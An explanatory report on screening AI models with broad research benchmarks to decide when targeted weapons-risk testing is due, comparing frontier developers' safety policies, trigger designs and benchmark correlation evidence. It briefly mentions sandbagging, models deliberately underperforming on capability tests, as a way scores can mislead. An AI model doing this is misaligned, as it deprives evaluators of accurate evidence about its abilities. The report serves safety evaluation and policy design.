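# Two-stage screening of AI models: using broad research capability to trigger targeted weapons-risk assessment

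## What a two-stage screen is and why unknown weapons invite one

Companies that train advanced AI models usually test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a person with little training to make a known biological agent or to break into a well-defended network. Writing such a test requires knowing which weapon is involved, which steps lead to it, which steps are hard, and what a useful answer would look like. Specialists can supply all of this for known weapons, but none of it for a class of weapon that nobody has invented. Examiners in 1930 could have tested a research assistant's general ability in physics, but not the assistant's usefulness to a nuclear weapons programme, because physicists discovered the neutron only in 1932 and nuclear fission only at the end of 1938.

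Two-stage screening builds on that fallback. A *screen* is a broad, inexpensive measurement that a developer or regulator applies to many models to decide which to study more closely. Here it measures general research ability: how well a model reads a literature, plans an experiment, or works out why one failed. Such a measure is a *research proxy*, because it stands in for the direct test that nobody can write. (In Microsoft's framework, a *leading indicator* is a general capability whose growth may precede a hazardous one.) The *trigger* is the point at which closer study becomes due, usually a score, but sometimes a rise in training computation or the passage of a set time. The *follow-up* is that closer study: domain tests, expert review or monitoring. A *restriction* is a limit on training, release or access. Crossing the trigger requires a follow-up but does not by itself require a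 restriction.

Two-stage screening rests on the assumption that finding a new way to do great harm is itself a research problem, so a model that could help solve it should also do well on harmless research problems. That seems a fair guess for general-purpose models but a weaker one for narrow models. A program trained only on protein data, for example, may do one kind of scientific work superbly and fail every general test. Many models that are good at research will also be of no particular use to a weapon-maker, so a high score is only a reason to look more closely.

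### One model, from first score to verdict

Suppose a developer tests a hypothetical new model, Heron, on research tasks from a dozen scientific and engineering fields, none of them about weapons, with a trigger of 60 points out of 100. With plain prompts, Heron scores 52. The testers then give it a code environment, a literature search and better instructions, and it scores 67. Using prompting, tools or fine-tuning to make a model show its full ability is called *capability elicitation*, and without it Heron would have stayed below the trigger. Even careful elicitation can fall short of what users later achieve. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability.

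With a score of 67, Heron is due for the follow-up. No specific threat has been identified yet, so the developer must first decide where to look. Heron's results are very strong in two physical sciences and middling in the life sciences. The developer shows these results to outside specialists and asks them about *bottlenecks*, which are skills or pieces of knowledge whose absence stops an actor from causing severe harm. It uses *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for collecting and combining their judgements. The specialists pick two fields in which an assistant as strong as Heron might remove a bottleneck. Testers write tasks for those two fields, and reviewers with the right background read Heron's output.

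If the reviewers find that Heron repeats textbook material and gets stuck where a competent graduate student would, the developer releases it as planned, watches how people use it in the two fields, and sets a date for another review. A large enough rise in *effective compute*, meaning training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, would bring that date forward. If the reviewers find that Heron gives real help with a bottleneck, the case and evidence about what to restrict go to whoever can impose a restriction. The reviewers may also be unable to tell whether Heron helps, which could well be the most common result when no one has described the hazard.

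Wren, a smaller model in the same family as Heron, scores 41 and is released without follow-up. If Wren is dangerous, the screen has missed it. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of hazardous models that it flags, which can't be estimated from the flagged models alone. A careful developer therefore also runs the follow-up on some unflagged models like Wren, as an *audit sample*. The screen can also fail at the top of the scale. Once the best models all score in the high nineties, the test has reached *saturation* and no longer distinguishes between them.

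### The same model under two other regimes

A developer could skip the screen and test every model in every domain. Heron and Wren would both go through the full set of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber tests. This is the safest course for hazards on the list, because the decision to test a model doesn't depend on a proxy. It is also the most expensive, and how much more it costs than screening depends on how many models would have crossed the trigger. A more serious problem is that a developer can only test the domains somebody has thought of. Heron could pass forty tests and still be good at something that none of them covers, and nothing in the procedure would prompt anyone to look for it.

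A regulator could instead restrict every model above a capability level. Heron, which scored 67, could not be released. The regulator would not need to describe the hazard, and developers would have little room to argue for an exemption. But a score of 67 on harmless research tasks is weak evidence about weapons capability, and much of the model's value comes from its research ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives the example of biological research capabilities that advance drug discovery and could also lower the barriers to biological weapons. Restricting Heron would certainly hold back drug research, but it would reduce weapons risk only if Heron could help with weapons work.

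With a screen in front, Heron gets weeks of specialist attention and Wren gets none, and neither is restricted until there is evidence. The design can start without a named threat, which is also the main advantage of the blanket restriction. But the screen may miss a dangerous model, and the follow-up may find nothing because the specialists looked in the wrong place.

Companies already separate the thresholds that call for more assessment from those that stop a release. The Frontier Model Forum describes "enabling capability thresholds", which may warrant more rigorous assessment and stronger baseline safeguards when crossed, and further thresholds that determine whether a company can safely continue training or deploy. The trigger in a two-stage screen is similar to an enabling threshold, but it is based on broad research capability, while the Forum's enabling thresholds concern abilities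 tied to a threat scenario, such as doctoral-level proficiency in biology in a biological weapons scenario.

### What published policies track

Company policies start from a list of threats. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the twelve policies developers had published by December 2025 and quotes their thresholds side by side. Some companies have since revised theirs. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the last column shows where the quoted thresholds use the word "novel".

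| Company | Threats the policy covers | Where "novel" occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN; AI research and development; cyber | CBRN; cyber |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical; cyber |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | – |
| Magic | Cyber; AI research and development; autonomous replication; biological | Biological |
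| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | – |
| Meta | Cyber; chemical and biological | Biological |
| G42 | Biological; cyber | Biological |
| Cohere | Malicious use, such as malware; harmful outputs | – |
| Microsoft | CBRN; cyber; advanced autonomy | CBRN; cyber |
| Amazon | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research | – |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber; loss of control | – |
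| NVIDIA | Cyber; CBRN; persuasion; discrimination at scale | – |

None of the twelve policies has a separate entry for an unknown class of weapon. Naver's "misuse" and xAI's "malicious use" are broad enough to cover one in principle, but the weapons named under them are familiar ones. Six policies provide for novel weapons, but only within an existing category. Anthropic's higher CBRN threshold covers helping state programmes design new weapons, and Meta's most demanding biological outcome concerns an agent with significant new capabilities. Specialists can still write tests for a novel pathogen because they know which laboratory skills are needed to make one.

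Six of the companies do list one kind of research capability, the ability to automate AI research. Their main worry is that AI progress would outrun oversight. Amazon's threshold comes closest to addressing weapons, since it mentions models that could speed the development of enhanced CBRN weapons.

The criteria used to draw up these lists favour foreseeable threats. Google DeepMind derives its thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish such policies, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one and names CBRN weapons. The Frontier Model Forum looks for a credible pathway to extreme harm and warns developers against becoming overly speculative. That requirement sensibly keeps far-fetched threats out of the policies, but it also excludes any weapon whose pathway nobody has worked out.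 The Forum notes that some developers look for unknown or emerging risks by studying how people use released models or by consulting experts from fields outside the current list, but it gives this practice only a short passage and attaches no threshold to it.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to covering unknown weapons. It has two capability levels, High and Critical, and reserves Critical for abilities that could realistically open up "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". Although that wording could describe an undiscovered class of weapon, the level applies only within a tracked category, and OpenAI tracks a category only if the risk meets five criteria. Two of these are that the risk is plausible, meaning somebody can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, and measurable, meaning the company can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential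 for that harm. So somebody has to describe the hazard before OpenAI can track it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical-level model in September 2026, in the cybersecurity category.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, provided for a dedicated workstream to find new categories of risk, under the heading "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version dropped that explicit mention. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI would now revise its framework once a threat became known, whereas it had previously treated unknown threats as a category of their own. He has a point, but a workstream for finding new risks doesn't settle what to measure in the meantime. The framework may change again, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite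 was under way.

OpenAI already screens models in two stages for the threat categories it has named. Every covered model first goes through automated "scalable evaluations", which have preset score levels that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can call for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies, outside evaluators or specialists trying to draw out harmful behaviour. This process lacks a first stage that measures something broader than the listed threats.

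### A filter for scrutiny

In AI policy, the idea goes back to an argument about training compute, the total number of operations a computer performs in training a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) proposed using it as an "initial filter" for closer scrutiny. Compute correlates with a model's error on its training task, error with capability, and capability with risk. Each link is loose, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. But a developer can easily estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as compute providers can check it. They argue that a crude proxy should trigger only light, provisional requirements, such as notifying a regulator and running evaluations, while more burdensome and definitive ones should wait for a better measure. Compute should not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs, beyond a few precautions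 that the developer may later drop. They cite older filters from other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins a thorough ecological risk assessment only after contaminants exceed some concentration, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires systemic risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. They also considered the AI rules of the day largely consistent with their view. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ but lets a provider show that a model above it poses no systemic risk. A later proposal, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), would tie the threshold to the largest model trained so far.

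A screen for research ability follows the same logic but measures capability instead of compute. Heim and Koessler left capability tests out of the first stage, arguing that a filter needs a measure that is easy to take and available early. Research tests cost more than counting operations and can't be run until there is a model to test, but they measure something closer to the danger. By the rule of proportion, that would justify somewhat more demanding consequences than a compute count does. It would not justify definitive ones, because the screen still has to infer from research ability that a model would be useful for a particular unknown weapon, and that is probably the weakest inference of all.

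Whether the exchange is a good one depends first on how much work the screen saves over testing everything and how many hazardous models it misses. It also depends on how specialists choose domains when no one has identified a specific threat, since Heron's developer would learn nothing from a follow-up in the wrong two fields. Finally, the screen has to remain useful as models improve. If every new model crosses the trigger, the screen no longer selects anything, and if the follow-up never changes a decision, crossing the trigger is only a formality.

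## What the first stage measures

The fullest written example of a general first stage is the leading indicator assessment in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company revised in February 2026. Testers put the company's most advanced models through benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The benchmarks cover six areas:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
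- long-context reasoning, which means reasoning over very long inputs
- spatial understanding and awareness
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft regards these as precursors to the dangerous abilities it tracks, which now include loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as the three in the earlier table. A model with frontier-level results goes on to a deeper assessment. The first edition, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), used the same six areas and defined the frontier by comparison with existing models, so it had no fixed threshold.

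Microsoft includes a benchmark only if it meets three conditions. The best models must typically score below 70%, which leaves room for a better model to stand out. The benchmark must measure an advanced general ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets. It must also contain enough prompts to even out the randomness in a model's answers.

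The 70% rule affects which abilities get measured. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a study of 18 models, includes scores on eleven general benchmarks. The best model scored below 70% on only three of them: two programming tests and GAIA, which tests multi-step assistant tasks such as searching the web and handling files. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, would have failed the rule because the best score was 77.8%. A developer who applied the rule to these eleven benchmarks would have measured programming and tool use but very little science.

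Microsoft calls general benchmarks the most useful leading indicator at present, but plans to move towards direct tests of the tracked abilities as those tests mature. The 2026 text already moves in that direction, with testers using the technical bottlenecks in Microsoft's risk models to help rule out some scenarios early. Direct tests make sense for a named threat, because a biology test is better evidence about biological weapons than a spatial reasoning test is. But a developer worried about unknown weapons would have to keep the general benchmarks even after direct tests for named threats had matured.

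### A low score as evidence of low risk

A developer also needs a reason for not assessing low-scoring models further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the usual reasoning, called "relative capability assessment", in which the developer compares a new model with models already evaluated. If the new model is broadly weaker than one that evaluators judged safe without safeguards, the developer can treat it as safe too. If the new model is about as capable as one that needed safeguards, the developer can release it with similar safeguards. For example, if reviewers have cleared Heron, the model that scored 67 in the earlier example, its developer has grounds for releasing Wren, which scored 41, without repeating the review.

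The comparison works best with benchmarks that correlate strongly with broad ability, such as tests of mathematical reasoning, scientific understanding and general problem-solving. If scores on those tests rise and fall with performance in specialised fields, a developer can infer much about a model's ability in a high-risk field without testing it exhaustively. The inference is mainly useful when the general score is low, which suggests that the model is also weak in the specialised fields. A high score does not show whether the model is strong in them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a relative assessment is usually enough for models well behind the frontier. It is less reliable near a threshold of concern, because a small gain on a benchmark could reflect a meaningful gain in dangerous ability. For this reason, the Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for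 further tests rather than too few.

A capable model can also score low because it refuses to answer or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Refusals can lower scores even when the screen uses only harmless questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a compliance rate of 81.5% on harmless requests in the company's safety tests. A tester who counted the failures to comply as wrong answers would underestimate the model. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check for refusals, use the same prompting methods for every model they compare, and make sure no model has seen the test questions in training. It also acknowledges that developers often do too little to check whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and that they run and score the same benchmark in different ways.

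The reference model, Heron, may not be safe with respect to unknown weapons. Its reviewers looked at two fields, so their verdict is weak evidence that either Heron or Wren is safe in a third. Months of public use without an incident would add some reassurance, but not much if few users had tried to invent a weapon. A low score therefore supports the claim that Wren is no worse than Heron more strongly than the claim that Wren is safe.

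### Measures closer to research itself

None of Microsoft's six areas is research itself. A model can answer a graduate physics question without being able to plan an experiment or recognise a failed one. Several newer benchmarks test parts of the research process. CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce published computational studies from their code and data. RE-Bench contains seven engineering problems from machine-learning research and compares models with human experts under time limits. PostTrainBench gives a model a fixed time to improve a small language model. A program can score all three, so they are cheap enough for a first stage. However, much of research is deciding what would count as success, and these benchmarks only include tasks where someone has already defined it.

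In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set tasks without that limit. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public, so an AI agent could not find the answers online or remember them from training. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data has shifted away from what a model expects. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, credits for graphics processors and access to the open web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

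The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers stepped in mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for more readable prose. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' early ideas, but discarded them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Reviews from AI tools often made the same criticisms of the drafts as the human experts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

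The same runs could have produced three different screening results, depending on how they were scored. The agents would have scored close to full marks if the screen counted completed engineering steps, but clearly failed if human experts graded the finished papers. If the developer used AI reviewers to save money, the result would have depended on the reviewer. The agents' own reviewing tool mostly returned a "Weak Reject", while the most lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts.

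A skilled group with a promising idea for a weapon may need only engineering help, which the agents were good at, while someone without an idea needs the research judgement that the agents lacked. A screen that scored only finished research would miss the help that agents could give the skilled group, so it seems better to report engineering and research judgement separately than to average them.

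Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent. They reran one of the two questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw many of the same failures, so a fault in the first set-up is a less likely explanation. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Such a limit would matter for any research proxy, because a developer who screened only the public version of the model would not measure its full ability, and a thief with the weights might be able to remove the limit.

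This kind of evaluation costs thousands of dollars per run and takes days of work from experts on the exact question, which is too much for a test meant to be run on many models. A few such studies could still show developers which cheap benchmarks give results that match expert judgement. The studies would have to cover more than machine learning, since a new weapon could come from physics, chemistry or biology. Kirgis and colleagues mention one parallel effort in the natural sciences, in which experts compare AI-written papers with published originals.

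Developers also report how much AI contributes to their own research. Kirgis and colleagues recount that OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but the model's 81-page system card, OpenAI's published safety document, doesn't mention this. Anthropic used a language model to judge which open-ended coding sessions succeeded, and cited Claude's rising success rate as evidence of AI improving itself. The main attraction of such figures is that they come from real work, which doesn't run out of hard problems as a benchmark does. But outsiders can't check them, they depend on how a company divides up its work as well as on how good the model is, and they cover only AI research. A sharp rise would be a good reason to look more closely at a model, though a low figure would be a poor reason to clear it.

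### How well general scores predict hazardous ones

The first stage depends on general ability and hazardous ability rising together. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provided an early measurement in *Safetywashing*, a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general benchmarks and rescaled them to a common scale. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of rescaled scores and *PC₁* the set of weights, the general score of model *i* is (*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores among the chat models.

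Ren and colleagues compared the general score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions about knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. They used Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 if the models come in the same order on both tests, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Their published coefficients are negative because they flipped the WMDP scale so that a high score meant a safer model. On the original scale, the general score correlated with hazardous knowledge at 0.875 in biology, 0.811 in chemistry and 0.860 in cybersecurity. Its correlation with GPQA, an ordinary science test, was lower, at 0.777.

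These figures support the assumption behind the screen, but training compute predicted hazardous knowledge about as well. For the 21 of 26 models with compute estimates, the coefficients for compute were 0.911, 0.830 and 0.857. On this evidence, a developer would have gained almost nothing by running general benchmarks instead of using training compute. That may no longer hold, because developers have since found more ways to improve a model after its main training run. In 2025, Microsoft described the link between compute and performance as imperfect.

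The range of models also inflates the coefficients. The chat models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to one many times larger, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the same warning about its own figures. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same subject category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, and some benchmarks covered models released over six years.

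Later work on general ability supports this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that all 28 pairings of eight benchmarks correlated positively. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* likewise finds one dominant dimension in benchmark data. The main pattern in the remaining variation is nicknamed "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Because that variation isn't pure noise, models with equal general scores can have different strengths. The worry for a screen is that one of those strengths could be hazardous.

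Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 scores cover newer models, and harmful tasks as well as harmful knowledge. Its researchers tested 18 models in 21 settings, because they ran some models both with and without extended reasoning. SecEval contains over 2,000 multiple-choice questions on computer security. PACEBench measures whether a model can carry out attacks on simulated computers by itself. The coefficients below come from ranking the settings by the published scores, and were not calculated by Shanghai AI Lab. The last column covers only the eight settings that scored above 65% on GPQA Diamond.

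| General test | Cyber test | All 21 settings | Top 8 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | SecEval (knowledge) | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | PACEBench (attacks) | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| GAIA (assistant work with tools) | SecEval (knowledge) | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| GAIA (assistant work with tools) | PACEBench (attacks) | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Across all 21 settings, the general tests predict nearly as well as they did in 2024. Among the strongest eight, GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, loses most of its predictive value, while the test of tool use keeps much more. Eight settings is a very small sample, and two of them use the same model. The comparison is also unfair to GPQA Diamond, because selecting the eight by their scores on it left little variation in those scores. Even so, a screen has to distinguish among the strongest models, and a high coefficient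 across small and large models together doesn't guarantee that it can.

Individual results show the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.7% on GPQA Diamond and 13.3% on PACEBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning scored slightly lower on the science questions (67.7%) but more than three times as high on the attacks (41.7%). These results suggest that a screen made only of question-and-answer tests would have ranked these models badly. But Shanghai AI Lab's GAIA and PACEBench scores agree closely, so some general tests are probably much better proxies for attack ability than others. The lab therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the ability to carry out autonomous attacks comes from specialised skills and strategic reasoning and doesn't follow directly from general capability.

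*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) is more sceptical, concluding that intelligence benchmarks are poor predictors of general usefulness. It finds that models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, often disagree with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is a fair objection to screening with a single puzzle test. It is weaker against a combined score, since Ren and colleagues found that theirs had a correlation of 0.621 with standing on an earlier version of LMArena. The objection is also limited because LMArena measures popularity with users, which is quite different from skill at research.

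All these coefficients concern hazards that somebody has already described. General ability tracked hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which is some evidence that it would also do so for an unknown weapon in a fourth field. But WMDP tests a model's knowledge, most of which is already on record somewhere. Inventing a weapon would take the kind of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing, and nobody has measured how that judgement correlates with anything hazardous.

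### Models that a general screen cannot see

A specialised model, such as a program trained only on protein data, gets a very low score on a general screen or none at all. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low on its own general index despite being very capable within their field. Correlations among general-purpose language models don't apply to such a program, because those models became good at biology by becoming good at most things, and the program did not. The reasoning behind a relative capability assessment then fails, because the program is weaker than Heron on every general test but may still be far better at the one task that matters.

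A small biological model that another organisation trained on modest hardware may never be screened. Microsoft applies its leading indicator assessment to models that fall under frontier AI laws and to models it has substantially fine-tuned, and this model would be in neither group.

As a partial remedy, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that domain experts look for models that have improved in a narrow, risky field without improving in general. Its example is a new ability to assist with laboratory work, which could justify thorough testing even of a model that scores below the frontier. However, the experts have to know which fields are risky, and they may not know this for a weapon that nobody has described. A developer could instead compare each specialised model with the best existing tool in its field and follow up on any large improvement. This would not require a list of threats,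 but it would require a separate test for every field, which would take much more work than a general screen.

A weak general model can also become more dangerous when somebody gives it strong tools. Wren doesn't have to understand protein design if it can turn a user's request into the right input for a design program, run the program and explain the output. Wren's score of 41 doesn't account for the help the user gets from the program. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with tools released later. It also notes that people can combine models with complementary strengths, such as one that produces good ideas and one that carries them out well.

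Scores from Shanghai AI Lab show how much a model's handling of tools can matter. QwQ-32b, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 90.0% on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, but only 8.5% on GAIA and 0% on PACEBench's attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 51.0% on LiveCodeBench, but 34.6% on GAIA and 16.7% on PACEBench. A screen based on programming or science questions would have put QwQ-32b ahead, although GPT-4o was the more capable attacker. Testers can reduce this error by screening a model with the tools its users are likely to have. They can't test with tools that don't exist yet, so if someone later connects Wren to a better design program, its old score will no longer describe what that person can do with it.

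## Where the trigger is set and when it is checked

After choosing its tests, a developer has to decide what triggers the follow-up assessment and how often to check for it. Published policies use four kinds of trigger: a fixed score, a gain over the last model the developer assessed, an amount of training compute, and the passage of time. Most policies combine at least two because each kind misses some cases. For example, a compute trigger doesn't fire when someone connects an old model to a better design program, but a time limit eventually requires that model to be tested again.

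### Fixed scores

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers that are still behind the frontier. It lets them rely on cheap benchmarks as long as three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a set level on every listed general benchmark. METR's examples cover exam questions, factual recall, mathematics and programming.
- The model scores below a set level on every listed benchmark related to a hazard, such as questions about laboratory protocols or tasks in finding software flaws.
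- The developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

If any one of these fails, the developer must adopt the fuller measures. METR leaves the levels blank and prints the scores of known models beside them as a guide. METR advises setting the general levels somewhat below the scores of the best models of early 2024, which nearly every new model now exceeds, and the hazard-related levels well below the scores of both human experts and the reference models. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%, so a developer following this advice would pick a level well under 57%.

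The condition about training data partly covers the specialised models that a general screen cannot detect. A language model with extra training on biological sequences would move on to the fuller measures even if all its scores were poor. But the condition applies only to chemistry and biology, so a developer worried about unknown weapons would have to extend it to special training in any science. METR also warns that biological design tools may need more evaluation than its template provides.

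In METR's template, the first model to reach any of the fixed scores goes through a "capability evaluation process", in which testers try hard to elicit hazardous abilities and an outside organisation reviews the result. After that, the scores no longer matter, and the developer must repeat the process for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. The developer must also halt frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's capabilities. A high score on a harmless exam could therefore lead to a restriction by default, which goes further than a pure two-stage screen.

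The *AGI Readiness Policy* (2024) of Magic, a coding-model company, uses a single public score as its trigger. If a model exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and mitigations to the policy before substantial further development or public release. This postpones designing the tests, as well as running them, until a model crosses the trigger. The delay saves a small company a lot of early work, but testers must then design the tests when they are most pressed for time.

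A single programming score is also a narrow basis for the decision. Both QwQ-32b and GPT-4o exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench in Shanghai AI Lab's study, although QwQ-32b completed none of the simulated attacks. The score depends on which problems the testers use. METR gives the dates of the problems behind its reference score of 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a fixed trigger needs to specify them too.

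### Gains and elapsed time

Anthropic used a two-stage procedure until early 2026. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a preliminary assessment established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if it showed a fourfold or greater rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also choose to order a comprehensive assessment. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

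Anthropic defined effective compute as a measure of performance, despite the name. A new model has *K* times the effective compute of a baseline model if it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline would be expected to, based on past trends, if trained with *K* times as much compute. This applies even if better algorithms produced most of the gain. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. It had no comparable measure for improvements made after the main training run, so it measured those in calendar time.

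The two limits were roughly matched. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the compute used to train frontier models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, and that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8. Together these give a factor of about 11.8 a year, so a fourfold rise would take log 4 / log 11.8 ≈ 0.56 years, or just under seven months. A developer moving at that pace would reach the six-month limit slightly before the compute limit, while one moving fast enough would reach the compute limit first.

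Anthropic hoped to finish a comprehensive assessment within about a month. It had to map the likely threats, run tests that gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills, show that people with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful help from the model, and forecast how soon that might change. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the threshold as crossed and apply stronger safeguards.

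As part of the mapping, Anthropic also had to argue that no threat outside its tests carried a substantial risk. This was the closest the policy came to requiring a search for unknown weapons. But the preliminary assessment covered only risk-relevant domains, so a gain in another science might never have led to the comprehensive assessment, where this argument was required.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, dropped the fourfold rule and the two-stage assessment. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report. Anthropic refined this rule in May. Under the July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),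 it compares the new model with all models whose risks it has already analysed in public, in a Risk Report or elsewhere. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models.

The replacement has a stricter schedule but a looser standard for capability gains. Every public model now comes up for review at least twice a year, so a low score no longer exempts a model like Wren. But nobody outside Anthropic can check whether a new model is "significantly more capable", because the phrase has no numerical threshold. The review requires a published analysis rather than a set round of tests, although a Risk Report must present the evaluation evidence for every model it covers.

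Anthropic had already tried a gain trigger for an ability it found hard to measure. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports concluding in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It also admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5. A developer could do the same for unknown weapons, since comparing a model with a reference model doesn't require a description of the weapon.

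### Compute and the EU's trigger points

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the European Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk, unless it can rebut the presumption. This threshold determines which providers have to assess such risks, but not how often they test. According to *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, because the Act defines systemic risk in terms of capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A fixed number of operations is a poor proxy for that definition because the capabilities of the most advanced models change over time.

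The rules on timing are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. The chapter provides for two levels of evaluation. Signatories carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute a model uses when it answers, or the tools and permissions it has. They must describe and justify their choice, but the Code does not set a specific amount of compute or number of months for these checks.

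Signatories must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and again under conditions linked to updates of the model's safety report. They identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and start again. Results from the lighter evaluations, from monitoring after release or from serious incidents can also lead to a broader assessment or a full one. So a new model needs a full assessment before release even if it does well in a lighter evaluation, whereas Wren was excused because of a low score. But signatories may reuse any parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

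Some of the numbers people associate with the Code come from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a company might comply. In the example, the company runs a lighter evaluation at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of later training, and before it gives a model new tools or opens it to new teams. A new capability on a benchmark can also be a trigger point. The company repeats the full process every six months for its most capable public models, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed. METR does not present any of this as its recommendation. The example has only a placeholder where the company should justify its trigger points, so it doesn't explain the choice of a doubling over a larger interval such as a quadrupling.

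### One model under each rule

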